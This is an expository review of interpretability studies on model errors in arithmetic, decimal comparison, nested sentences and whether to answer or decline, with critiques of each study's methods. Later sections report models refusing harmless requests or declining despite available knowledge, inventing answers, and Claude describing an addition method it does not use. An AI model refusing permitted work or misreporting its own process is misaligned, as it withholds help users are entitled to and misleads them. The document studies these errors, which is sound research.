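When every rule is active, the model answers 158. If the remainder neuron doesn't respond to this pair of numbers, the model answers 168 instead. The rules that normally produce right answers also support numbers close to those answers, so the error doesn't require a separate mechanism that favours 168.

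Ablation experiments suggest that the rules matter. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implement one rule, accuracy on prompts where the rule applies fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy also fits this account, because the other rules still contribute to the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's score. The researchers conclude that errors come mainly from weak support for the right answer.

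This evidence falls far short of showing that the mechanisms supporting the correct answer were outweighed. The difference was small, and the researchers didn't report how much the same neurons contributed to the model's wrong answer. They also identified the important neurons using only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they could have missed any component that is active mainly on errors.

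Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture rather than steering a finished model. Llama3-8b's gains of 0.1 to 6 points under RASteer are consistent with this. Pythia's improvement in multiplication is harder to reconcile with it, although better weighting could also improve a bag of rules. Pythia's gain in division may come from a stronger preference for answering 0. Half of the division prompts in Nikankin and colleagues' data have that answer, and if Rai and colleagues' data are similar, such a preference would raise accuracy without making the model better at division.

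### Two paths that cooperate

Partial results can complement each other instead of competing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the sum, another computes its last digit, and the model combines the two results to get 95.

Combining the two paths works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. Neither path could determine the sum alone, and each narrows the other's candidates without promoting a different answer.

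On this account, an error would show which path was inaccurate. A rough estimate that is too low could produce 85, which still has the right last digit, while an error in the last-digit path could produce 94 or 96. Strengthening one path at the other's expense would not fix either error. An explanation based on competition would lead researchers to look for a mechanism that favours 85, when the model may only have a poor estimate of size. (Ranking 9.11 above 9.8 is a different kind of error, in which associations unrelated to the quantities seem to interfere.)

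When a user asks Claude how it added two numbers, it describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1, but the traced computation works differently. A model's correct description of a procedure is therefore poor evidence that the model has that procedure and that it was outweighed by a shortcut.

Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed a third path. Researchers also disagree about how addition works in other models. IAIFI, a US institute for physics and AI, describes research that found models represent numbers as helices, which combine a steady increase with cycles, such as one that repeats every ten numbers. The models then add using what the researchers call the Clock algorithm. For example, moving forward 9 from 6 on a dial with ten positions ends at 5, the last digit of 15.

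That seems more like a single procedure than a bag of rules, but the accounts may overlap. A neuron that responds to remainders could be detecting one of the cycles, and Nikankin and colleagues regard an earlier finding of periodic features as a partial view of the mechanism they describe. The disagreement matters for explaining errors, because an imprecise clock and a badly weighted set of rules can produce the same wrong sum.

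### Plausible meaning against grammar

Researchers have also inferred shortcuts from behaviour alone. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another, and a reader can tell who did what either from the grammar or from knowing that dogs chase cats. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same structure, but a reader who relied on ordinary expectations would get the roles reversed.

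Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built 360 such sentences with one to six nested clauses, half of them plausible and half implausible. They made the implausible ones by giving each noun the verbs that belong to another noun in the sentence. They put 9,720 questions to DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without extended reasoning.

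Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausible and implausible sentences gave similar results at first, but by six clauses the plausible ones were ahead by more than 9 points. The gap also depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| What did X do? | 78.8% | 51.2% |
| Who did this to X? | 74.6% | 59.5% |
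| What is the consequence of X's involvement? | 14.8% | 20.4% |

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models increasingly rely on meaning instead of grammar as sentences become more deeply nested. They suggest that, in the last row, the models follow familiar associations instead of the actual chain of events.

Some results fit this less well. Questions such as "What did the entity that was chased do?" depend directly on the nested structure, yet plausibility changed accuracy on them by only 1.8 points. Scoring may also account for part of the largest gap. The researchers describe checking the automatic scores by hand only for plausible sentences, where they corrected about 1% of them. Most of these corrections involved answers to "What did X do?" that were right but incomplete. Such answers may be more common for implausible sentences, which use longer verb phrases such as "prescribed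 medicine to", but they would have to be very common to explain a 28-point gap.

Extended reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 43% to 92% on the easiest questions about implausible sentences with six nested clauses. Claude can therefore work out the relationships in these sentences when it writes out intermediate steps, though that doesn't show that a mechanism for doing so was active but outweighed when it answered directly. The comparison with people is too small to help much, because it had only three volunteers, who answered six questions about each of eight sentences. Plausibility helped them at some depths of nesting and hurt them at others.

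Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't test parsing directly. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences could come from competition, where one mechanism favors typical events and promotes "the dog", while another follows the grammar. Or the model may have a single weak mechanism for grammar, which meaning helps in plausible sentences but not in implausible ones. Either explanation would produce a gap that grows with depth.

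Neutral sentences, such as ones where a man, a woman and a boy greet, notice and thank one another, would help to separate these explanations. If models do worse on implausible sentences than on neutral ones, expectations are leading them to wrong answers. If they do equally well on both, plausible sentences just provide an extra clue. Wrong answers on the implausible sentences offer another test. Each noun's usual verb appears elsewhere in the sentence, so a competing mechanism should make that verb an unusually common wrong answer. Madhusudan and colleagues give an example from Gemini's written reasoning, in which it picks "cycled around" as the bicycle's action although the grammar requires "orbited", but they don't count how often this happens. Even a high count wouldn't show where in the model the two answers compete. Of the three models, only DeepSeek-V3 has openly available weights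 that outside researchers could use to find out.

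## Irrelevant associations in number comparison and arithmetic

Several language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and the associations these numbers have outside arithmetic may explain why. Software version 9.11 follows version 9.8, verse 11 of a Bible chapter follows verse 8, and 11 September follows 8 September. On this account, the models can compare decimals, but mechanisms that respond to versions, verses or dates push them towards the wrong answer.

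Tokenization could explain the error without any irrelevant associations. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) points out that 9.11 often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will find that 11 is larger than 9. Software versions and Bible verses are ordered by the same rule, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The model may have learned from such text to compare the parts that tokenization produces. Ni considers Llama 3's method, which splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, an improvement on the usual one. It doesn't prevent the error, which still occurs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in both studies below that looked for an internal cause.

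### Suppressing neurons linked to Bible verses

The best-known evidence for irrelevant associations comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In *Monitor* (October 2024), Meng, Huang and colleagues presented a tool that shows which MLP neurons are active on a prompt, groups them by concept and lets users suppress a group. The tool uses the database from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), for which a fine-tuned language model wrote a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the tool showed neurons linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses.

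Meng and colleagues then gave the model 1,280 comparisons and set different groups of neurons to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 linked to Bible verses | 76% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 54% to 57% |
| Neurons linked to three concepts combined | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

Suppressing the Bible-verse neurons removed nearly half of the errors. If the model became better at comparing numbers, this is good evidence that a correct mechanism was already present but losing a competition, because zeroing a neuron adds no information about which number is larger.

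Meng and colleagues caution that the neurons may distract the model in general, rather than through Bible verses specifically. They add that a neuron can have several roles, so its description may leave out the one that matters here, and that the result may reflect overfitting.

The random control is weaker than it looks, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons and most have little to do with any given prompt. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that zeroing 28 neurons in layer 18 of the base model lowers its accuracy on addition from about 94% to 24%. A random draw of 500 neurons from the whole model would have only about a 3% chance of including any of those 28, so random neurons would seem irrelevant to addition as well. A stricter control would zero 500 neurons that are equally active on the prompt but linked to some other concept.

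The choice of test items is a bigger problem. In every one of the 1,280 comparisons, the number with one decimal digit is the larger. A model that always picked the shorter number would score 100% without comparing anything, so zeroing the neurons may just have made the model favour shorter numbers. Other pairs would separate these possibilities:

| Pair | Correct comparison | Digits after the point read as whole numbers | Always the shorter number |
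|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| 9.8 and 9.85 | 9.85 | 9.85 | 9.8 |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | 9.80 | No preference |

If suppressing the neurons corrected the model's answer on the first pair but made it wrong on the second, the suppression would have created a bias instead of revealing an ability. The third pair tests the associations more directly. With the added zero, reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers gives the right answer, but 9.11 still looks like a date or a verse. If the model still chose 9.11, the associations would be the more likely cause.

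A user of the same tool describes a similar fix in a comment on *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders*. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The tool showed neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressing them produced the right answer. This is a single anecdote, and a user who tries enough groups of neurons will probably find one that changes the answer when the model is nearly undecided.

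### Numbers as digits and as strings

Another explanation concerns how models represent numbers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue that models represent each digit separately rather than relying mainly on a single quantity for the whole number. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that added approximate quantities would more often be off by 1 or 2.

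Levy and Geva found a similar pattern in comparisons, using pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama 3 8B was right on 94% of pairs that differ in the units digit, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If the model compared quantities, the pairs that differ in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

To look for the digits inside the model, they placed the ten digits around a circle, with digit *t* at

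(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

and trained a linear map from the model's activations to these coordinates, one map for each decimal place. On numbers left out of the training, the maps recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Treating the whole number as one position on a much larger circle worked less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses these digits. On the circle, reversing a digit's coordinates moves it by five places, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. They made this change at layer 3 while Llama 3 8B processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable change to a linear representation of the number's value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digits influence the output,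 but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also uses other representations, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

Their experiments cover only whole numbers, and representing digits separately doesn't by itself cause the error with 9.11. Comparing 9.11 with 9.8 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, because 1 is less than 8 in the first decimal place. The error arises if the model lines up the digits after the decimal point from the right, as it should with whole numbers, so that 11 has a tens digit and 8 doesn't. A model that accurately represented 11 and 8 as quantities would make the same mistake, because the error comes from choosing the wrong comparison.

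That choice may depend on whether the model treats the digits as a number or as a string of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference in size between the two numbers, on a roughly logarithmic scale, and with the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. On average, the difference in size alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, character changes alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%.

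The share explained by characters alone depended on context. It rose to 31% when the prompt wrote the numbers as `str(…)`, which marks them as text in Python, and fell to 16% with `int(…)`, which marks them as integers. It never disappeared, so the string reading influences the ratings even when the prompt rules it out. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports a related result for models that turn text into vectors for search. Their similarity scores for numbers follow shared characters more closely than numerical distance, even in recent models.

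Marjieh and colleagues then tested cases where the two readings favor different answers. In a typical prompt, the model has to choose between test tubes with chemical concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when the target is close to 785. The second is much closer in value, but the first differs from 785 by only one character. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the similar digits 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47%, 19% and 0.41%.

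The 8-billion-parameter model's errors look like the result of a competition, but they could also come from weak comparison without any pull towards similar digits, since a model that guessed would choose the wrong tube half the time. A control in which both tubes have the same number of digits in common with the target would show how much the string reading adds to the errors. Marjieh and colleagues also leave open whether changing the activations could switch a model from one reading to the other.

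### One question in three formats

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly ranks 9.8 above 9.11 when the prompt is "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:" but gets it wrong when "Q:" comes before the question and "A:" after it, and also in the official chat format. The correct answer in one format suggests that the model can compare these two numbers, although it could also come from a preference for shorter numbers in that format. Tokenization can't fully explain the errors, because the model presumably receives the same tokens for the two numbers in every format.

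The details are less certain. The paper reports the chat format's error rate as 100% in one place and 95% in another, and an appendix presents the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works.

Sandoval compared the two formats with the logit lens and found a clear difference at layer 25 of 32. In the working format, the token "9" became the top prediction, with a probability given as 22% in the text and 58.5% in a figure. In the failing format, it stayed at 0.3%, while "both" reached 36.5%. Sandoval interprets layer 25 as the point where the model commits to the right answer. However, "9" is the first token of both 9.8 and 9.11, so its high probability suggests that the model is about to output a number but doesn't show which one.

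The repair takes place fifteen layers earlier, at layer 10. Copying a whole layer's activations from the working run into the failing run produced gibberish, but copying only the attention part of layer 10 made the model choose 9.8. Copying that part in the other direction made the working format fail. The same patch did not work at layers 9 and 11.

The implications for competition depend on what Sandoval copied, which the paper describes in two ways. If it was attention weights, the right answer must have come from the failing run, but if it was the attention layer's output, the answer could have come from the working run. The patch also matched tokens by their position from the start, and the extra "Q:" shifts every later word, so many activations would have gone to the wrong word.

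Sandoval reports that the repair succeeded in all 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But the trials ran at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always takes the most probable token. Running the same prompt 1,000 times therefore repeats one result and provides no evidence about other numbers. For that, Sandoval tried five pairs:

| Pair | "Q:" and "A:" format | After the layer 10 patch |
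|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not applicable |

The text reports success on 80% of the pairs, but the table shows the error in two pairs and a repair in one. The number with one decimal digit is again the larger in all five, so these pairs also can't be used to detect a preference for shorter numbers. A model that always treated the digits after the point as whole numbers would get every pair wrong, but this one failed only on the two that contain ".11". Something more specific than tokenization may be involved, though five pairs are far too few to establish it.

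The paper's main claim is that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and odd-numbered heads don't. Its evidence for this is also inconsistent. The introduction says the repair needs all 32 heads in the layer, but the abstract says any eight even-numbered heads are enough. One table reports a 0% success rate for a single head, but a figure reports 100% for each even-numbered head used alone. The claim is also implausible because heads are numbered arbitrarily, so nothing in the model's design makes head 4 more like head 6 than like head 5.

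Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which would take about 6.5 million runs. He also reports a total computing time of four to five hours, processing prompts one at a time, so the model would have had to produce more than 360 answers a second. The head results can't be accepted as reported, and the layer 10 repair needs an independent rerun.

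Sandoval also attributes the error to competition between features, with those that detect the question-and-answer format overriding those that compare magnitudes. The format features were about 1.5 times as active in the failing format, but this is only a correlation. Sandoval acknowledges that the features' labels are based on when they activate, not on causal tests.

### Comparisons that activations contain but answers don't reflect

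A model can fail to say which of two numbers is larger even when its activations contain that information. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55% of the questions correctly, but a linear classifier trained on its activations at the end of the prompt identified the larger number 95% of the time. Across seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the models answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, while the classifiers were 94% to 99% accurate.

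A gap of this size suggests that the model represents the correct comparison but something else overrides it. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the competing mechanism seems to be a crude bias toward the second number, which both models almost always named regardless of the values. But as Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge, a trained classifier can detect information that the model never uses. The classifiers also became accurate only in later layers, perhaps too late for the rest of the network to turn the comparison into an answer. That would explain the failure without a competing mechanism.

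Fine-tuning on such questions raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 55% to 96%. This shows that the model can learn to answer correctly, but not that it already had a working mechanism, because fine-tuning can build new ones.

Yuchi and colleagues also report that the models compared numbers in the *same* notation with 100% accuracy, which seems to contradict Transluce's 55% for the same Llama model. Both results could be right if Yuchi and colleagues tested few pairs like 9.8 and 9.11. Their prompt also included a worked example, which may have helped. If these differences explain the gap, the error is a weakness on particular pairs and prompts, not a general inability to compare decimals.

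There is little evidence about newer models. Ni claims that state-of-the-art models still rank 9.11 above 9.9 but presents no test of that pair. In Ni's own tests of decimal comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at least 90% accurate on much longer numbers than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. These scores measure only final answers, so we can't tell from them whether misleading associations have disappeared from these models or are just overridden more often.

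### Irrelevant details in word problems

In a word problem, the misleading material can be in the prompt itself. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with variations on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. Some versions changed the numbers, and others added a numerical detail irrelevant to the answer. Suppose a problem reads, "Mia picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, but five of them are smaller than average. How many apples does she have?" The answer is 70, but a model might subtract the five and answer 65. According to Ni, such details lowered performance by up to 65% in some models.

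Those results are for models from 2024, and Ni's newer tests don't update them because the clause they add to the problems is a further step, not an irrelevant detail. GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the main version of GSM-Symbolic and 94.3% on the version with the added clause. Some of the other scores are odd enough to suggest a fault in the testing. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the longer problems (85.5%) than on the main ones (75.7%), and Gemini 3 got only 26.4% of the main ones right with minimal reasoning.

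Ni attributes the failure to a missing ability to represent which numbers are relevant. Competition between mechanisms would produce the same drop in accuracy, for example if one mechanism tracked the requested quantity while another treated "but five of them" as a cue to subtract. A model that solves the problem without the extra detail can do the addition, but it may not be able to recognize an irrelevant number.

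The arithmetic may work normally in either case, since 65 is what remains after subtracting five from 70. If attention heads gather the numbers first, as they do in Llama3-8B on bare arithmetic prompts, the error could lie in what those heads copy. One test would compare "five of them are smaller" with "some of them are smaller", and then block attention to "five" in the failing run. If the model then answered 70, the number would have been interfering with a calculation it could otherwise complete. To show that the model has a mechanism for judging relevance, researchers would also need to find components that respond differently when the five apples are rotten and the question asks how many are good to eat.

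## Default refusal and the signal that a name is familiar

If a user asks which sport an invented person plays, a model should say it doesn't know of that person. A model can wrongly name a sport anyway, or wrongly decline to answer about a real person whose details it has stored. Claude 3.5 Haiku's pathway for declining, the earlier example of gating, is the best-documented mechanism for choosing whether to answer.

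### An invented name and a famous one

Lindsey and colleagues studied the pathway with the made-up name Michael Batkin. When they used Haiku as a plain text predictor, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball," a reasonable guess because such a sentence usually goes on to name a sport. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

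The researchers traced the first word of the apology with an attribution graph. Features related to sport were pushing the model to name one, but a parallel pathway pushed harder towards "I apologize". That pathway runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are also active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. These features have two main sources of input:

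- features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant
- features for unfamiliar names, which respond to the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and to first names in general

The model can decline to answer without any evidence that Batkin is unknown. In a conversation, it is inclined to decline by default, and the signal that a name is unfamiliar stays active unless other features suppress it.

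The name "Michael Jordan" suppresses the default refusal. Features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. By a separate route, the Jordan features also promote the answer, "basketball", alongside a general pathway for naming a sport.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the real model. When they turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. These features evidently allow an answer without determining what it is. When they turned the features down on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

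Other results fit the account less well. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not by itself make the model decline, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. This case, like the others they published, was chosen because the method worked on it, and the replacement model they traced only partly matches Haiku. The interventions are good evidence that the circuit exists, but they don't show how often it determines whether Haiku answers.

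### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

Haiku sometimes answers when it should decline. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. The guess is plausible because Karpathy works on deep learning. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

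None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough on the Karpathy question, the model declined to name a paper, and when they turned them up on the Batson question, it invented one.

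A familiar name is only indirect evidence that the model knows the answer. A model that recognizes Karpathy can probably say what he works on, but it may not remember the title of anything he wrote. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a guess based on who the question is about.

To study this distinction, researchers need to label individual facts as well as names. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) labels each pair of an entity and a relation as known or forgotten, based on the scores the model gives to the possible answers. It then trains linear classifiers to detect the difference in the model's activations. For example, Karpathy's field could be labeled as known and his papers as forgotten.

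### Finding the features in Gemma 2

Researchers had already found similar features in smaller open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

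The researchers then looked at activations at the last token of each name. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. For each feature, they calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and used the opposite subtraction to find features for unknown names. A feature that is active on 70% of known names and 5% of unknown ones, for example, has a separation of 0.65. To find features that work across all four categories, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each one by its lowest separation in any category. The best were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the smaller model. One responds to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

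These features do not separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones perfectly. Ferrando and colleagues also tested them on 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended, and repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Unfamiliar-name feature active | Familiar-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The researchers acknowledge that some of the songs may have appeared in the training data. Some new songs may also share a title with an old one. Even so, a model that declined only when the unfamiliar-name feature was active would try to answer questions about many songs it had never encountered.

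The features' activity had almost no correlation with the probability of the token, so they don't seem to simply respond to words that are hard to predict. They could still track how often a name appears in the training text. In that case they would measure fame, which would predict right answers only because models learn more about famous things.

### Turning the features up and down

To test whether the features cause refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat versions of the models 100 questions about unknown entities in each category. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question:

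new activation = old activation + α × feature direction

They also tried removing the direction for unfamiliar names from the model's weights, so that no component could write to it.

| Change | Effect in Gemma 2 2B | Effect in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn up the unfamiliar-name feature | Declines almost 100% of questions | Declines more often |
| Turn up the familiar-name feature | Declines slightly less often | No decrease in refusals |
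| Remove the unfamiliar-name direction | Declines much less often | Declines less often |

The effects in Gemma 2 9B were similar to those in the smaller Gemma but weaker. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base models, which had not yet been trained to decline, so that training probably reused an existing signal.

In Gemma and Llama, only the signal for an unfamiliar name has a strong effect. Haiku showed nearly the reverse. Turning up its known-answer features made it answer, but turning up its unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline. The circuits may differ, but the researchers also used different methods and intervention strengths, and only the Haiku experiment used features for a known answer as well as a known name.

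The near-100% figure also required strong steering, about twice the size of the activation itself. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the effect of steering strength (α) with a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. It refused at α = 200, 300 and 400, described him as a professional soccer player at 500, and refused again at 600. At 1,200 it output a word fragment, then an apology. Steering along the direction can clearly cause a refusal, but these erratic results make it hard to infer how much the feature contributes at its normal strength.

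### Effects on recall

The same features influence whether the model retrieves the fact. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 are among the later heads that move facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they do so for several kinds of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Raptors" and "NBA".

Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unfamiliar-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and turning up the familiar-name feature increased it. To check that these effects were specific, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature with ten random ones, averaging over the attention heads in later layers:

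| Model | Familiar-name feature raised attention more than | Unfamiliar-name feature lowered attention more than |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 random features | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is Gemma 2 9B, where the top unfamiliar-name feature had little effect on attention, although the second-best one had a larger effect than nine of the ten random features.

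This makes the refusals harder to interpret. When steering makes Gemma decline a question about a famous player, the model may have retrieved the fact and declined anyway, or the heads may have failed to retrieve it because they were no longer attending to his name. Researchers could check by measuring the right answer's score at the end of the prompt. If the score is as high as usual, the steering has blocked the answer without impairing recall.

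### A model that answers by default

Some models are not inclined to decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including obscure ones about events before its training data ended. One asks who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147.

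All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The model got two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong but never refused one. Refusals in this model therefore seem to depend more on a recent date than on a weak memory. Kazei found directions that lead to refusal but no concentrated feature for inventing an answer. In his account, the model's ordinary way of answering produces an invented answer when the fact is missing.

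Kazei then pushed the model's activations in a late layer towards refusal, just before the first word of the reply. When the push was strong enough, every reply began like a refusal, but only about a third became complete refusals. The others went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, gave the same rate. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, 87% of the refusal openings became complete refusals with a strong push, and 30% to 40% with a weaker one.

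Pushing Qwen in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left answers that were already right unchanged. Kazei concludes that the direction "gates the opening speech act rather than the knowledge behind it." This is compatible with the effect on attention in the study by Ferrando and colleagues, because they intervened at the name, before recall was complete, while Kazei intervened near the end of the computation. (Qwen graded its own replies in this study. A stricter grader with web access mostly agreed with it.)

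A default that evidence can override also appears in a task unrelated to names. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that insert a concept such as "bread" into the activations of Gemma 3 27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default, and features that respond to the insertion suppress these gates. Different concepts activate different detecting features, but these suppress a common set of gates. The chat model never reported an injected thought when nothing had been inserted. The base model, which lacks this circuit, reported one about 40% of the time, whether or not a concept had been inserted.

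### Refusing although the answer is available

Meng, Huang and colleagues give an example of the opposite error in *Monitor*, the Transluce publication that also reported the Bible-verse experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to identify Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, although changing the activity of some of its neurons brought out knowledge of him.

This is weaker evidence that the model already knew about him if the change itself could have supplied the answer. If the change strengthened neurons related to computer security, for instance, the model might describe anyone as a security researcher. Applying the same change to a question about an invented person would test this. Correct details that the neurons' topic doesn't suggest, such as the title of a paper he wrote, would be stronger evidence.

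Kazei's results are a reason not to assume that refusals usually hide knowledge. When he pushed Qwen away from refusing, most of its refusals became wrong answers, as one would expect for questions about events too recent to be in its training data. A fair test of unnecessary refusal would use facts that the model gives correctly in another format.

Models also sometimes decline harmless requests because the wording sounds alarming. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "blow up" a photo to poster size but explain how to enlarge one. Its answer to the second request shows that it didn't refuse the first for lack of knowledge.

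Lindsey and colleagues found connections in Haiku that could produce this error. Features for particular dangerous concepts, which are mostly active in ordinary text, feed into more general features for harmful requests. The general features are mainly active in conversations and lead to a refusal. In the photo example, a feature for explosions might activate them even though nobody is asking about explosives.

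That is only a conjecture, because Haiku was right to refuse the request they traced. The request was for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will write an advertisement for either chemical alone, so in this case it responds to the combination and not just to a worrying word. The refusal features also fall into several loose groups, which suggests that the decision is more complicated than a single threshold.

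### A gate or a contest

Lindsey and colleagues write that the apology "outvoted" the sport on the Batkin question, which describes a competition between two answers. They also found that familiar names inhibit the features behind the apology, which is a form of gating. Both descriptions can fit the same circuit, because the two possible openings compete at the output, while earlier features determine how strongly the model promotes the apology.

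It still matters which part decides the outcome. In a pure contest, the model answers whenever an answer has enough support to beat a fixed push towards the apology. In a pure gate, the model answers whenever the name is familiar enough, however little support any answer has. The table uses invented scores and assumes that both the push and the gate's threshold are 4:

| Question | Familiarity of the name | Support for the best answer | Pure gate | Pure contest |
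|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 9 | 8 | Answers | Answers |
| Batkin's sport | 0 | 2 | Declines | Declines |
| A paper by Karpathy | 5 | 3 | Answers wrongly | Declines |
| The field of a little-known researcher, which the model has stored | 2 | 6 | Declines | Answers |

Karpathy's case looks like a gate because reducing the activity of the known-answer features made the model decline to answer. The wrong answer alone is weaker evidence, since a contest could also have produced it. The ImageNet paper is famous, so its title may have had strong support even though it was the wrong answer.

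No threshold for the gate can prevent both invented answers and needless refusals when the signal measures familiarity and the question requires a specific fact. In the table, raising the threshold to 6 would stop the model from inventing a paper by Karpathy, but it would also block every question about people whose names score 5, including questions the model can answer correctly. Lowering the threshold to 2 would let the model answer about the little-known researcher, but it would also let through more invented answers.

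Ferrando and colleagues did find a signal more closely related to whether the answer is right. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they looked for features whose activity just before the reply differs between right and wrong answers. The feature that best separated the two also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's activations therefore contain some warning of an error even when it answers. But a model that declined whenever this feature was active enough would still give many wrong answers and withhold some right ones.

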